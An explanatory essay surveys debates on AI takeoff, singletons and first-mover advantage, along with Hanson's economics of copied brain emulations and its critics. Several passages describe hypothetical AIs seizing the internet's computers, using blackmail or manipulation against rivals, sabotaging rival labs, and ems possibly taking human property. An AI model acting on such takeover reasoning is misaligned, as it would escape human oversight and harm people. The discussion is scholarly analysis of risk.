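In one scenario, an AI passes the critical point of self-improvement and reaches superintelligence within weeks, and other projects are too far behind to do the same before it can overcome all opposition. In another, the first AI to take over the internet's computers keeps other AIs off them, then holds back competing projects through economic power, blackmail, covert action or manipulation.

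In the remaining example, a close race, one AI solves protein folding three days before its rival and builds molecular nanotechnology, machinery that assembles things atom by atom, six hours before it. It then uses its own fast tools to disable the rival's research before that research succeeds. Yudkowsky imagined the route from protein folding to working nanotechnology taking about a week, much of it spent waiting for laboratories and couriers. A mind running a million times faster than a human's would have more than nineteen thousand years to think in that time. Since 2020, software has predicted the shapes of most proteins well without anything like this happening, although predicting a shape is much easier than designing a molecular factory.

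In this example the two projects are nearly level, and a lead of hours is enough to win even if all the leader's earlier gains have spread to its rival. The argument now depends entirely on there being a threshold past which a project wins immediately. The tool would have to work the first time, against an opponent who is six hours from having it too.

The usual precedent is the atomic bomb. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's 2014 online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities with its first few bombs and kept building more. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had just recovered from losing much of its territory and army. Neither opinion can be tested, but the doubt is reasonable. The American monopoly lasted four years, and people still disagree about whether it would have been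 enough.

A slower takeoff also weakens the case that one project will win, because it gives rivals longer to catch up and makes the whole plan depend on secrecy among people who may disagree about the future of mankind. Under Yudkowsky's 2008 post, a commenter (evidently Hanson, since the replies call him Robin) wrote that if a takeoff lasted two years and the AI became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. The reply was that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. Other readers cited Google's source code and hedge funds' trading programs as well-kept secrets. One asked what the project would do if an insider threatened to go public unless the programmers changed the AI's goals.

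### The will to use it

In his note on the singleton, Bostrom wrote only that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or nanotechnology could use it to stop others from catching up, especially in technologies essential to its security. By 2014 he was asking whether such an agency would do so. The answer is not obvious, since the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly between 1945 and 1949 to conquer the world.

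Bostrom listed things that might restrain a human organisation from trying to take over the world. People seldom risk everything for a chance of owning the world, because doubling their wealth would not be worth twice as much to them. They often settle for a good enough result. They may be unsure whether they have an advantage, or what would happen if they used it. The leaders of a takeover have to worry about their own followers, and conquest kills people and uses up money. Bostrom argued that these restraints would probably hold back an AI less. It might value resources without limit, and it could act as a single will and judge its chances better.

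That argument works for an AI that has open-ended goals and that no one controls. It is much weaker for a laboratory whose AI does as its directors ask, because the directors are subject to all the human restraints. The leader also held back in the one clear precedent, the American nuclear monopoly.

Yudkowsky reaches the same conclusion without assuming ambition. An AI with the wrong goals would have no special wish to defeat anyone, but it would rearrange the matter around it to suit those goals, including people and rival laboratories. An AI with good goals, which he called a Friendly AI, would have to stop people from building other AIs, because one of them would eventually be hostile and strong enough to do irreparable damage. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck until the ace of clubs turns up. An AI designed to stay below a fixed level of ability would not remove the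 danger unless it could defeat or prevent stronger AIs.

### One actor, a majority or everyone

Yudkowsky drew a theory of strategy from this reasoning, sorting ways of reducing risk by how many people must cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if one person or small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group, such as a legislature or the world's governments, to cooperate. A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and determination in one place to complete a particular task.

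He thought unanimous strategies were unworkable, and majoritarian ones workable only with decades of effort and some luck. He considered local strategies usually the most plausible, since raising a hundred million dollars is far easier than changing global politics. But which kind is available depends on what AI turns out to be like, which nobody can choose.

| If AI is like this | Strategy | What has to go right |
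|---|---|---|
| No single AI can do catastrophic damage, and a majority of Friendly AIs can contain a few bad ones | Majoritarian | Most developers build safely |
| The first AI cannot do catastrophic damage, and one Friendly AI working with human institutions can fend off any number of bad ones | Easy local | Somebody builds one safe AI |
| The first AI past a key threshold can either destroy humanity or protect it from later AIs | Hard local | The first one is safe |
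| One AI can destroy humanity despite the Friendly ones, and none can stop people from building more | Unanimous | Nobody ever builds a bad one |

Yudkowsky planned for the hard local case, in which someone must build a Friendly AI correctly at the first attempt, before anyone else builds an AI to a lower standard. He could not prove that this case was the real one, but he argued that planning for it was safer, because a bridge built for trucks also carries cars, while one built for cars may collapse under a truck. He reasoned that an AI that stayed friendly through an abrupt jump in ability would probably stay friendly through a gradual increase, and that if no jump came, people could switch to making most AIs safe.

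This is a strong argument about engineering, and it shows why odds of only 24% are not a reason to dismiss the first-mover case. It is less convincing about politics. If a group secretly prepares to be first because it believes the first will decide everything, it gives other groups a reason to hurry. The preparations could therefore do harm even if the jump never came.

### Why some of them welcomed a singleton

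Bostrom thought it could be good for one project to win, and his 2005 note lists four kinds of problem that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve.

The first problem Bostrom names is arms races, which can end in enormous destruction or extinction and are costly even without war. The second is a race to colonise space. In Hanson's model, colonists who spend more of the resources they find on travelling faster reach the next place first. Their successors face the same choice, so the race uses up resources that everyone could have put to better use. Bostrom also names extreme inequality, in which one state, elite or individual gains a decisive advantage and uses it to harm everyone else or to take most of the world's resources. Finally, evolution might lead to a dreadful future for humanity's descendants, which a singleton could prevent by changing which traits are advantageous.

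A project that wins an AI race and takes over is an example of the inequality that concerns Bostrom, and he notes that the privileged group might itself form a singleton. His remedy is to create a singleton beforehand, which could share the benefits more fairly. A singleton would also end later arms races, but if it arises from a race between AI projects, the world has already faced the dangers of that race. Two of his four reasons therefore favour a singleton formed by agreement over one formed by winning a race.

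Yudkowsky's reasons have more to do with survival over very long periods. He observed that attack has been stronger than defence for most of history, and that there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion, only a balance of terror between nations. The United States and the Soviet Union came close to war over Cuba in 1962. He thought that a civilisation run with the usual human mixture of wisdom and folly might last another century, but not a million years. An even chance of lasting a million years requires an average yearly risk of about seven in ten million. He did not think human institutions could keep the risk that low, and saw minds better than ours as the solution.

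In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky described the good outcome as a superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background and vanishes once nobody needs it. Its makers would have it work out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, rather than program their own politics into it. He insisted that nobody could fairly call this "a God to rule over us all". A commenter, evidently Hanson, replied that a love for what everyone would choose is still one person's love, and that many people would see an attempt to build an AI to take over the world "as an act of war against them".

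Bostrom also acknowledged drawbacks to a singleton, mainly that if it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. "All the eggs are in one basket", he wrote. A good singleton might reduce this danger by keeping a variety of societies inside itself, but that protects people from local mistakes more than from the agency at the top. Some singletons would also impose a heavy bureaucratic burden, which might or might not outweigh the gains from coordination. Using force to create a singleton while others still had the power to resist could be disastrous.

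These arguments are harder to weigh because a singleton could be permanent. Bostrom thought that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might keep one stable for ever. In Yudkowsky's default scenario, researchers with shallow insight build an AI whose values drift as it rewrites itself and then become fixed. Either benefits or mistakes could last for ever, so the case for a singleton depends on how likely its makers are to get it right.

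### Competition as a passing phase

Bostrom based his prediction of a singleton on a long historical trend as well as on AI. Bands of hunter-gatherers gave way to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, and he extrapolated this trend to a single agency. He thought surveillance, lie detection and better communications might help bring about a singleton, while cryptography might hinder the more centralised kinds. A catastrophe could also build support for one, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations. The trend is uneven, however. The United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193, mainly because empires broke up, so political power has spread out in one respect even as international institutions have grown.

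On either route, competition among many powers is temporary. Writers who accepted this had little reason to ask what centuries of competition between AI firms or populations of machine minds would do to people. They worried about competition mainly before one project won, when fear of losing would make the eventual winner careless, so their remedy was to make sure that the winner was safe.

The same premises may lead one reader to conclude that the competitors should merge so that nobody has to hurry, though, and another that the right side must reach human-level AI first. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took the second view in 2024 when it recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to do so.

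Under these premises, the losing side also has a motive to attack. If the first to finish controls everything permanently, a state that sees its rival about to finish has very little to lose by striking. Bostrom touched on this when he wrote that trying to prevent a singleton can also be costly and risky. The danger of such an attack comes from competition itself, and it could arise even if the leading project's AI were perfectly safe.

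## Hanson's view that many competing uploads are the likely future

Robin Hanson expected competition to continue after the arrival of uploads, which are human brains copied into computers. He described billions of copies of a few capable people competing for work much as people do now, but faster and for far less pay. He published the argument in 1994 and was still defending it in 2016. It depends on uploads arriving before designed AI and on competition among them being very hard to stop. Hanson thought this outcome was tolerable, but most of his critics disagreed.

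### Copying a brain without understanding it

Hanson had spent nine years in AI research, and his impression was that designing a mind from scratch might be one of the hardest design problems. If so, computers might match the brain's raw processing power well before anyone knew how to program them to think. Neuroscientists could meanwhile solve the more modest problem of how a small unit of the brain, such as a synapse or a cell, changes state when its neighbours act on it. Technicians could then upload a person by recording the state and connections of every unit, without knowing how the brain enables people to do arithmetic or fall in love. In the same way, a programmer who knows the old programming language can move a program to a new machine without knowing how the program works.

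Hanson expected good enough models to exist because the units of a brain interact only in limited, local ways, and because small disturbances do not wipe out a mind. A model can therefore miss some detail and still behave like the original. He granted that such models might be hard to find.

Engineers could not learn how to design a mind just by having a working copy of one. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, compared the brain to tangled financial software from decades ago that survives only as compiled code. People can run such a program, but extracting a general design from it is very hard. Hanson's argument depends on this, because if engineers quickly learned from the first uploads how to build better minds, the age of uploads would end almost as soon as it began.

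Hanson expected the change to come suddenly. Until uploads can earn a living, few people have a reason to pay for one, and after that investors can profit from making them.

### The contract lawyer

A human lawyer takes about twenty-five years to raise and train, but an uploaded copy of one can start work as soon as a factory finishes its hardware. Money and law are therefore the main limits on how fast the number of lawyers grows.

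Hanson imagined an upload who practises contract law and does not care whether more people like her exist. Somebody offers to pay for a copy, which would have to start without her possessions, spouse or job. She may agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, even if the copy has to borrow the money for its own brain and body and repay it from its wages.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten thousand human lawyers each earn $100,000 a year, and that their clients will keep spending $1 billion a year on contracts no matter how little lawyers charge. A copy of Hanson's upload needs $4,000 a year for its loan, $3,000 for power, space and repairs, and $3,000 to find life worth living, so she will accept new copies as long as the wage is above $10,000. A second upload wants $30,000, and no human lawyer will work for less than $60,000.

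| Yearly wage | Jobs | Who does them |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10,000 | Humans |
| Just under $60,000 | About 16,700 | Copies of both uploads |
| Just under $30,000 | About 33,300 | Copies of the first upload |
| $10,000 | 100,000 | Copies of the first upload |

The final wage depends only on the least demanding upload who can do the job, not on what the second upload or the ten thousand humans would like to earn. If a third upload would accept $9,000, the wage falls to $9,000 and the first upload's copies lose their jobs. There are now ten times as many lawyers as before, and one upload can fill all those jobs after its copies double only seventeen times.

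Hanson partly saw a weak point in this example. Once one family of copies holds every job, no rival will work for less than $30,000. If the family stopped at about 33,300 copies and kept the wage just under $30,000, its members would together earn nearly $670 million a year more than their minimum. Hanson therefore assumed there would be enough willing uploads to make such a conspiracy unworkable, though he also noted that some families might centralise decisions about copying to control prices. The arrangement depends on loyalty, because each member could gain by secretly making more copies, but copies of one person may be unusually loyal to each other. Carl Shulman later developed that possibility in his work on copied minds as superorganisms.

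### How selection would change values

Few productive people today would work for bare subsistence, but Hanson argued that this would not keep wages up, because the people willing to accept lower wages would soon make up most of the population.

Among humans this kind of selection is slow. He cites the Hutterites, a religious group in the United States who averaged nine children per family for a century. Such a group grows about 4.5 times in a generation, so it needs more than a hundred years to grow a thousandfold. An upload whose copies double every month grows that much in ten months. If one upload in a thousand copies herself at that rate and the others never do, her copies make up half the population after ten months and 99% after seventeen. They also inherit her values far more exactly than a child inherits a parent's.

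Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people with extreme and pliable values, since they would be the most likely to repay. Hanson thought somebody might also use drugs or even torture to change an upload's values, starting again from the same saved copy each time. He did not advocate this, and he suspected ordinary human variety would make it unnecessary.

Hanson expected selection to favour lineages of uploads that got the best long-term return, so he did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible. Lineages that copied themselves recklessly would run out of money, and those too reluctant to copy themselves would shrink. Some leisure might survive because it makes people more productive, but "frills" that do not would disappear. Raising children would seldom be profitable. Many uploads would think of the end of a short-lived copy as something like forgetting a party after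 drinking too much.

As early as 1994, Hanson described how competition could change what minds want without any malfunction or abuse. He did not class this as a danger, and he mentioned it partly to reassure readers that uploads would value their hard lives.

### The growth model

Four years later, *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 1998) put the argument into equations. It modeled the effects of "uploads or AIs", so its conclusions did not depend on which arrived first.

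Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* starts from a standard formula for total output, Y = A·Lᵅ·Kᵝ·Mᵞ, where L is labour, M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital and A is the general level of technology. Ordinary computers make workers more productive. Machines that can replace a worker count as labour, so L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is machine labour.

1. While computers are expensive, nobody builds machine workers. The wage is proportional to output per person, so it rises as the economy grows.
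2. Computers get cheaper until a machine worker earns its owner as much as the same money spent on an ordinary computer. Investors then buy both, which keeps the two returns equal.
3. From then on the wage follows the price of computers. If that price halves every two years, so does the wage.

The growth rate is (a + α′h + γ′p)/(1 − β − γ′), where a is the yearly improvement in technology, h is human population growth and p is the rate at which computer prices fall. Before machine workers, α′ and γ′ are α and γ. Afterwards, α′ is zero and γ′ is α + γ, because labour is now manufactured. Hanson used α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, a = 1% and h = 1.5%, with computer prices halving every two years, which makes p about 35%. Growth is then 4.3% a year before the change and 45% after it. The workforce grows by about 80% a year after the change, so output per worker still falls.

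The faster growth comes mostly from the falling price of computers. If that price halved every four years instead, the same formula would give growth of about 25% a year, still several times faster than before. Hanson also assumed that factories can produce machine workers instantly and that nothing wears out, which both speed up growth. He called his estimates conservative mainly because technology in the model improves at a fixed rate. In a version where it improves with experience, growth can accelerate without limit.

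Human wages can rise with the economy if people insist on human service for some jobs. If human labour keeps a 0.05 share this way, the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. People who own a constant fraction of all capital also get richer even if their wages vanish, and Hanson's optimism about ordinary people depends on that ownership.

In *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008, Hanson argued from history instead. He estimated that the human population doubled about every 250,000 years in the hunting era, that output doubled every 900 years in the farming era, and that it now doubles every 15 years. Each new era grew between 60 and 250 times as fast as the last. He concluded that after another such jump the economy would double in a week to a month. His own factors imply slower growth, with a doubling every three weeks to three months. Two past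 jumps are also very little evidence for the size of a third, and he described them as clues that it would be foolish to ignore.

Hanson thought only cheaper labour could cause such a jump, since wages are about two thirds of income in rich countries. He compared jobs to a landscape and machines to a rising sea. As machines take over some jobs, the work left to humans becomes more valuable, so wages can rise for a long time. But an upload could do nearly everything the person it was copied from could, so a small fall in the price of uploads would let them take over a wide range of jobs at once.

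### The Age of Em

*The Age of Em* applies the same reasoning to a whole society of "ems", Hanson's word for emulated people. Hanson (2012) explained the method in an earlier talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, where he said he was trying to be conservative by taking standard social science and working out what it implies. He assumed little regulation, because economists predict supply and demand best in that case. He also limited himself to an early period, when engineers can copy an em but cannot merge two of them or take out only the part that does music.

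Hanson suggested that firms might select only a few hundred of the seven billion humans to upload, and that these few would have trillions of copies. An upload, or "em", could run at up to ten million times human speed, at a cost roughly proportional to its speed. About four fifths of the work would be office work in virtual reality.

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, quotes the book's estimate that the economy doubles every month in his review on Econlib. Two years at that rate would make it almost 17 million times larger. But an em running a thousand times faster than a human experiences a month as 83 years, so its economy would seem to grow much more slowly than ours does.

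The blogger Scott Alexander (2016) reports in *Book Review* that Hanson thought the age of em might last only a year or two by the calendar. He also quotes Hanson as expecting his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and in at least 10% if they may not hold.

Hanson's example of a plumber in his 2012 talk shows why such a life is hard to judge. Each morning a thousand copies of the plumber go off to do two hours of plumbing, and then all but one end. The survivor has the rest of the day off and remembers a lifetime of short working days. But if he is awake for sixteen hours, about 99% of the hours he and his copies spend awake that day are work.

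### Why Hanson would not stop it

Hanson advised governments to accept uploads and, if voters demanded action, to tax them rather than ban or segregate them. His main reason was that total wealth would rise, so it should be possible to make almost everyone better off. For example, someone who earns $50,000 a year and owns $100,000 in shares might lose her job to an upload, but if the economy doubles every eighteen months and her shares keep pace, they will be worth $1.6 million after six years. A neighbour who loses the same job and owns no shares would have no income unless the state shared some of the gains with him. Hanson recognised this problem and advised people to diversify their savings. He also acknowledged that political systems often fail to find deals that benefit everyone.

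Hanson thought a ban on uploads would not last because some country would develop them anyway. He also thought delay would make the change worse and more sudden. Computers would keep getting cheaper while politicians argued, so the first few uploads could run faster and copy themselves more cheaply, and latecomers would have less chance to compete. He therefore encouraged technologists to speed up work on uploading, whereas in the 2013 race model the danger comes from haste.

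Hanson opposed segregating uploads from ordinary people because he thought it would make war more likely. He argued that wars usually happen between separate groups. Short people do not plot to kill tall people, because they are friends and trading partners and because anyone who joined in might be the next target. He concluded that uploads should live, work and borrow money among ordinary people, and that treating them as property would be especially unwise.

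### The argument with Hughes

The bioethicist James Hughes called this scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in a 2004 book, and Hanson objected that Hughes had misread him. They published their emails as Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*.

Hughes thought governments could change the outcome by limiting how many copies an upload makes, capping the working week at fifty hours and requiring every upload to spend at least 30% of its computing time on itself. He saw nothing wrong with preventing copies, because he did not think people who do not yet exist have rights. Hanson leaned towards giving them moral weight. He thought that creating a life worth living is good, and that a law which raised wages by preventing most uploads from existing would have a large downside.

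He also doubted that such laws could work. In his example, an upload costs $1 a year to run, the legal wage is $100 a year, and John Smith wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. Hiring them legally costs $1 million a year, while making 10,000 copies of himself costs $10,000 plus the expense of hiding the computers. His copies are unlikely to report him. To catch him, inspectors might have to examine every computer able to run an upload efficiently, in every country. Hughes agreed that the rules would need global governance, though he thought better technology would make enforcement cheaper.

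Hanson and Hughes both accepted that uploads would be very poor without a worldwide authority, which narrows their dispute. Hughes ended by recommending Bostrom's idea of a singleton that guides competition. Hanson complained that Hughes had mistaken a forecast for a recommendation, since economists usually start with a simple model with little regulation and then add policies. The complaint is mostly fair, although Hanson's 1994 essay does give policy advice, most of it against interference.

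### Would the copies be docile?

In his review on Econlib, Caplan asked why firms that can copy anyone would not choose the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. If they did, most of Hanson's account of how ems befriend, court and argue with one another would be wrong. Caplan also asked why owners would not use pain or the threat of death to motivate their ems, as Stalin's officials did with prisoners and even nuclear scientists.

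In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that human workers have varied a lot while remaining recognisably human. Between about 1820 and 1850, men in the United States, France and Germany worked 68 to 75 hours a week. He thought the best guide to ems was the few hundred most productive people alive today, who are not motivated by torture.

To measure how much the disagreement mattered, Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged about 80% of the claims wrong. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson excluded four quotations and counted disagreements in twelve of the other nineteen, or 63%. Six of these came from Caplan's belief that ems would be like robots, and without them the figure was 31%. Hanson added that he had found no research showing that robot-like workers are the most productive.

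In *Robin's Turing Test*, Caplan answered that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners do not have to spend anything on frightening them. Hanson reports in *Caplan Debate Status* that Caplan expected slavery because most people, and therefore their laws, would not regard ems as human. Hanson had read up on the economics of slavery and still found no reason to expect that all ems would be slaves or that they would lose their personalities.

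Caplan's argument is stronger on one point. Employers today have to tolerate independence in their most productive workers because those workers can quit, but someone who owns a worker cares about output minus the cost of control. Hanson had also suggested in his IEEE Spectrum article that if docile minds were the most productive, the robot world might consist mainly of trillions of copies of a few of them. Neither man had evidence about owned minds doing creative work.

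Caplan's attack on the growth figure was less successful. He argued that hundreds of bottlenecks, such as zoning rules, would prevent the economy from doubling every month. Hanson replied that similar obstacles had delayed farming and industry without preventing them, and that a city or nation which removed them might quickly dominate the world. His answer relies on rivalry between governments to defeat regulation, and that rivalry would make safeguards less likely as well as making fast growth more likely.

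Caplan also questioned whether humans would survive. If ems live through a hundred generations in one calendar year, and each generation has a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, the chance of a seizure that year is about 40%. Hanson replied that he had only offered "a reasonable hope" that ems would treat humans as their retirees. After the two debated that October, Hanson, who advised against delay, wrote in a comment on Econlib (2016) that he had meant to put the chance of ems exterminating humanity within a year at 30% at most.

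### Which comes first?

Alexander admired *The Age of Em* but thought its premise was backwards. Engineers built cars without copying muscles and aeroplanes without flapping wings, so he expected them to build thinking machines before they understood brains well enough to copy one. He also accused Hanson of holding AI to a stricter standard than emulation. In surveys, AI researchers predicted human-level AI in less than fifty years. Hanson preferred informal conversations, in which researchers told him that their own fields had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, a pace that implies two to four centuries. But for emulation, Alexander wrote, Hanson relied on a few enthusiastic futurists and apparently asked no neuroscientists.

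Alexander also objected that ems would not stay as human as Hanson assumed. Employers could give them simulated stimulants with no bodily side effects, or control the reward centres of their brains directly, so that they wanted to think only about work. Alexander saw this as a step towards an economy in which machines make goods for other machines and no human purpose remains. Hanson thought such extreme submission implausible.

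So far, Alexander seems to have been right about the order of arrival. In his 2012 talk, Hanson said emulation required fast parallel computers, detailed scans and a good model of every type of brain cell. Computers have improved enormously since then, and scans have improved too. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons, and in 2025 the MICrONS project published one for a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

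The cell models are further behind. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but not how each one responds or what state it was in. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of a tiny worm with 302 neurons since 1986, yet thirty years later Alexander described the attempts to simulate it as "a litany of failures". Programs that learned from text now draft contracts and write software, and they were made without scanning a brain. In a footnote to his 1994 essay, Hanson wondered whether the hardware of the time might already be good enough to run a slow AI contract lawyer.

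### AI agents that firms can copy

Most of Hanson's economic conclusions would hold even if the machines that replace workers were not uploads. In the 2012 talk, he said that if firms could copy any machine able to replace a worker, they could train one worker and make a million copies, the population would explode, wages would fall to the cost of the machine, and humans would live off their property. The machines would have friendships, gossip and love affairs only if they were emulated people.

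A firm can already run thousands of copies of the same AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own. But today's agents cannot do every part of most jobs, and in Hanson's growth model, machines that do only some of the work tend to raise the value of the remaining work. In the model, wages start to fall when machines can replace people across most jobs.

If that happened, nobody would have to ask the agent in the contract-lawyer example whether its life was worth living, so the $3,000 for that purpose would disappear and the floor would drop from $10,000 to $7,000. A developer would also own the agent and set its price. If several developers sold equally good lawyers, competition would push the price towards the floor. A developer with the only good one could charge just under what the cheapest human asks, so human lawyers would still lose their jobs, but clients would save much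 less and most of the gain would go to one firm. Hanson's result therefore depends on how closely matched the developers are.

Hanson's ems begin as people with their own wants, and selection changes those wants over many rounds of copying. Developers, by contrast, train an AI agent's behaviour before they sell it, and they have commercial reasons to make it obedient. Caplan's guess about docile workers may therefore fit AI agents better than ems, if the training works.

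Hanson's argument for peace is the one that applies least well to AI agents. He expected ems to respect human property partly because they would remember being human and would have human friends. In 1994 he thought a similar case for integration applied to any AI capable of wanting to revolt, but an AI agent has no human past. Whether it respected people's property would depend much more on its training and on laws it had reason to obey.

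## The view that competition among many would destroy what people value

Hanson thought that uploads in a crowded economy would have lives they were glad to live. Other writers in his circle feared that competition there would gradually remove whatever makes a life worth living. In their scenarios, every system works as its makers intended and nobody means harm. Some minds or firms give up a little of what they value to get ahead, the others copy them or dwindle, and the process repeats.

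Hanson himself supplied an early mathematical version of this process, although he wrote it mainly to explain why astronomers have found no aliens.

### Colonists who live for speed

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) imagined a wave of settlers spreading between the stars. A colony grows at one star and launches "seeds" towards others, and the seeds that survive start new colonies. Hanson assumed that whoever lands first owns the star, because he could not see how anyone would enforce a claim against ships flying at a large fraction of the speed of light.

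Hanson asked which colonists would be at the front of the colonization wave after a long time. If a colony launches N seeds and one in A arrives, it leaves N/A successors on average. He showed that the colonists at a stable frontier are those with the highest average speed, counting both the flight and the years spent growing at each star, that still keeps N/A from falling below 1.

Suppose a colony doubles its resources every ten years, each seed takes as many resources as the colony started with, and one seed in a thousand survives a flight of a hundred years. Colonists who launch after a hundred years of growth send 1,024 seeds and leave about one successor. Colonists who wait another ten years leave about two, but each of their generations takes 210 years instead of 200, so after 4,200 years they are one star behind. Colonists who launch after ninety years leave half a successor on average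 and die out. So at the front, growth at each star only makes up for the seeds lost in flight, and colonists have nothing left for any purpose other than speed.

Hanson compared the wave to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. This would explain why we see so much unused starlight and matter, since a wave could have passed here long ago and taken only what supported fast growth. He noted that the analysis might also apply to our descendants. He did not present it as a warning, but Bostrom and Carl Shulman later did.

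The extent of the burning is less clear than the title suggests. When Hanson described the paper on the Extropians' list, Wei Dai objected that the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions, so the interiors might be left fairly untouched. Hanson doubted that they would stay that way for long, but said that someone would have to work out a model. *Space races*, a later report from the Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's settlers make short hops and so go through many generations. Settlers who travel very long distances at a time have few generations, so selection has much less effect on them.

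Hanson thought the most serious omission from his model might be slower waves of colonists with different preferences, who could follow the first wave and live on the starlight it had ignored. His model shows that the fastest-growing resources go to those in the greatest hurry, but it does not rule out worthwhile uses of the remaining resources.

### Minds that drop what does not pay

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom applied the same reasoning to minds in two scenarios. In the first, "mindless outsourcers", people become more competitive by renting programs to do their arithmetic, then choose their words, then manage their lives. If none of the programs is conscious, the population could remain economically active but end up with no experiences at all. In the second, "all-work-and-no-fun", minds remain conscious, but humour, love, games and art disappear because they take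 time away from earning.

Sotala (2012), in *Technology will destroy human nature*, argued that people would stay recognisably human only if, among other things, they were unable to become mindless outsourcers. He compared AIs that ignore human life and property to "Spiegelman's monsters". In the 1960s the biologist Sol Spiegelman let the genetic material of a virus copy itself in test tubes that contained everything it needed, and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh tube. After 74 transfers the genetic material had lost 83% of its length. The lost parts had helped the virus infect bacteria, which it no longer needed to do.

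Selection in the tubes removed whatever gave no advantage in the new environment. Competition would remove consciousness or play only if they used more resources than they helped to gain, and nobody knows whether they would. If conscious thinking turns out to be the most efficient way to do some kinds of work, competition would preserve it.

In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that the United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s, because tractors and cars had made most horses not worth feeding. He thought that once labour is cheap to copy, people might stay competitive only where customers prefer a human, as some now pay more for handmade goods. He also pointed out that people, unlike horses, own capital.

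The chapter then considers the machine workers themselves, in a passage headed *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* Bostrom warned readers not to answer this by imagining how they would feel if they worked constantly and never saw their families. *Superintelligence 18*, part of Grace's online discussion of the book, lists the points he considered instead. Employers would probably select uploads who like work, and uploads would be free of some present causes of misery, such as injury. But they would stay happy only if happiness helped them work harder, or at least did not get in the way.

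Bostrom's worst case is a society full of economic and technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them, which he called a Disneyland with no children. The image prompted Scott Alexander to write *Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), a speculative post on Slate Star Codex that he admitted ended in "total crackpottery". Seventeen days later, he returned to the subject in a much more influential essay.

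### Uploads that are willing to be deleted

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposed a mechanism by which competition could lead to the outcome Bostrom described. He argued that the winners among uploads would be "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

Human productivity varies a lot with tiredness, boredom and distraction. An upload can save its state when it is at its best. For each short job, the group starts a copy from that state and deletes the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold for any task that takes less than about an hour. The group can also try different kinds of training on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best performers as the basis for the next generation and delete the rest. An upload who cares about its own survival would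 refuse to take part in either scheme.

Deletion also keeps the group loyal. Each copy begins with the motives of the saved version, which the group can test exhaustively, and the group deletes it before experience can change those motives.

Shulman argued that some people already hold views that would let them accept being deleted while other copies of them live on. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third leaned towards thinking that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. Shulman acknowledged that the survey did not ask about deleting one of several copies. He added that a soldier who would die for her country once might do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects.

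Hanson had already argued that uploads would multiply until wages only just covered the cost of their hardware. At that point, a modest productivity advantage decides which uploads survive. Suppose an upload's hardware costs $3 an hour, a superorganism's fresh copies finish three jobs an hour, and an ordinary upload finishes one. Competition pushes the price of a job down to $1. The ordinary upload then earns $1 an hour and cannot pay for its hardware.

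A government could forbid all this, but its economy would then grow more slowly than the economy of a country that allowed it. If economies double every few weeks, the permissive country could soon have most of the world's wealth and military power, so other governments might abandon their rules before that happened.

Shulman describes a hypothetical war between two powers, one populated by a superorganism and the other by ordinary self-interested people. Either can destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Self-interested people would each face a 90% chance of death, while for the superorganism the losses would be much like an ordinary day's deletions, and fewer than four doublings would restore its numbers. The threat of retaliation may therefore deter the self-interested people but not the superorganism.

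Shulman concluded that superorganisms would raise the risk of a singleton with bad values but make unrestrained competition less likely. Copies with stable, identical values could staff an entire police force, army and civil service, which would make a singleton easier to create, and they could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny. They could also reassure one another through joint inspections, and a singleton formed in that way would prevent unrestrained competition. Shulman thought such competition could force uploads to accept alterations that made them more productive but changed their values or risked insanity. He worried that this might happen before any singleton had formed, and he recommended choosing and testing the first uploads with great care.

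In a 2010 talk in Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied the argument to any software that could replace human workers in nearly every job, not only to copied brains. A company that runs AI agents already starts new copies for new tasks and ends them afterwards, without needing a theory of personal identity to persuade them to accept this.

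### Property instead of loyalty

Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observed that both evolution and human organisations produce strong shared values within a single brain or a team, but much weaker ones across a species or a nation. Even people with identical values can coordinate badly. The parts of a large system also adapt to different local conditions, and finding and correcting the resulting differences in values may take a lot of effort.

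He thought the saved-state method would also hold back innovation. If one copy becomes an excellent tax lawyer and another an excellent surgeon, there may be no way to merge what they have learned, and a single master copy trained in both may be worse at each. He also thought that making human minds more loyal would probably weaken some other trait, such as mental agility, because evolution had already been selecting for devoted teamwork for a very long time.

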